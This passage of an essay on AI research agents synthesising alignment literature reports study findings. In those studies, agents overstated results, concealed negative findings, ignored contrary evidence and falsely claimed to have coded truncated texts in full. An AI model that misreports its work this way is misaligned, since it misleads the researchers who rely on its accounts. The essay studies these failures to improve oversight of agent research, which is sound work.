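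A better query would be "which kinds of alignment training changed behaviour on which tests?" Most of the works fit a conditional answer. Training on cases like the test worked on the test but not on separate audits. Training that taught reasons generalised further in Anthropic's older models, and Lindsey's word "often" leaves room for that. The real disagreement is between Kutasov's team and OpenAI over whether training on documents has lasting effects. They used different models, documents and later training, any of which could explain it. Neither one-sided summary in the table would lead a reader to that question.

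### How research agents treat evidence against them

Two recent projects tested agents on research work, though neither looked at literature reviews on alignment. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, from graphic design to planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average.

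*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

Each of these habits could narrow a review. An agent that relies on its first attempt may not revise a slanted query, and one that struggles to pick out key findings may give a decisive contrary study no more space than a minor one. If it also prefers its own output, asking it to compare its summary with an expert's would be a weak check. But Epoch AI's tasks come from a single organisation, and the results don't show which papers the models failed to find.

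*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* tested AI agents on 100 tasks drawn from published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task gave the agent the background and the unsolved problem but withheld the paper's answer. Eight combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs. An AI judge then checked each run's code, logs, data and report for 45 kinds of failure. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

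| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Noticed a severe flaw in its own review and did not fix it | 82.5% |
| Overstated its findings and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| Noted contrary evidence but ignored it in the conclusion | 60.8% |
| Stopped searching the literature too early | 54.9% |
| Accepted results from tools without question | 39.4% |
| Fitted the design or analysis to an outcome chosen in advance | 39.2% |
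| Found useful knowledge but did not apply it | 33.9% |

Agents failed to act on evidence more often than they failed to find it. One of the 45 failures is confirmation bias, illustrated by a case from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent was using data it had generated to test how accurately models could detect slips. No model exceeded 85 per cent accuracy, so it reported that the hypothesis was refuted. In its discussion, it said it was "plausible" that its artificial data was harder than real data, but dismissed the idea with three irrelevant arguments. Yet accuracy had reached 100 per cent on an earlier version of the data, which suggested that the difficulty came from the settings the agent had chosen.

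This case involved no literature search, so it bears on synthesis only by analogy. The agent had an objection and evidence for it, but used neither to change its conclusion. Rules outside the model could help with such failures, for example by blocking a report until the result or the claim changes, but they can't recover a hypothesis the agent never considered.

Another case is closer to a framing problem. Qwen3.7-Max read the original paper on how batteries degrade and acknowledged that the paper's method worked, but pursued a different question. When the evidence refuted its hypothesis, it reinterpreted the result within the same framework, and its self-review did not check whether it was answering the right question. Such cases seem to be less common than shallow searching. The published shares imply that agents stuck to a narrow set of hypotheses in at most about a quarter of runs.

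MiniMax-M3 collected 8,729 works from 15 broad queries, but had abstracts for only 3,979 of them and judged the rest by title. It opened only a few sources properly, including the most relevant review. In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported that it had coded two historical texts in full, although the retrieved pages were cut off partway through. A researcher reading an agent's methods section should therefore check how many of the reported works it opened.

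These frequencies are rough. Every run had a fixed budget of time and text, which may explain some of the early stopping, and the researchers did not report how well the judge agreed with experts on each failure. They found the same main failures in all eight combinations, including the strongest, but the models were weaker than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and it is unknown whether the failures persist in newer models.

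### Many framings at low cost

Agents can repeat a search with far less effort than people can. A researcher with a week to spare might try two or three wordings. An agent could search for a claim and for its denial, then for each group's name for the technique, and then for each kind of test. On the generalisation question, it could search separately for "midtraining", "synthetic document fine-tuning" and "character training", among other terms. Runs in the diagnostic study averaged 92 steps, so a dozen searches would be feasible.

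This works best if each agent starts from its own wording and does not see the others' summaries. Otherwise the first summary could shape all the later searches. A final step should combine the findings themselves, with their sources, rather than the summaries. A person or model also has to think of the neighbouring vocabularies, because twelve searches that use variants of one phrase will mostly return the same papers.

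Separate searches also give a way to estimate recall without a finished review. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch, returning it to the water and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same calculation works for two searches:

total ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

If the first search finds 30 relevant items, the second finds 24, and 18 appear in both, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18, or 40. The searches found 36 distinct items between them, so about four are still missing. The formula assumes that the second search is no more likely to find items the first search found than items it missed. Two searches by one model in one index usually break this assumption because both find the best-known work. The overlap is then too large, and the estimate of what is missing is too low. Using different indexes, models and vocabularies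 makes the searches more independent, but the estimate still won't include work that neither search could reach.

No published study has measured whether AI systems narrow the evidence when they synthesise alignment research. The experiments on agents used invented worlds, medical claims or general research tasks. Chen and colleagues measured the methods their agents produced, not what the agents read.

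Researchers could test directly whether the wording of a question affects the evidence an agent reports. They could choose several disputed questions, such as whether alignment training generalises, and give the same agent a favourable, an unfavourable and a neutral wording of each. They would run each wording many times, letting the agent use its own summaries to guide several rounds of searching, and ask experts from both sides to label the findings in the final reports as supporting or contradicting the claim. If the wording does affect the evidence, the share of contradicting findings should differ between wordings, and the gap should grow with each round. The comparison doesn't need a complete list of relevant work, so researchers could run it before anyone has produced a systematic review of the field.
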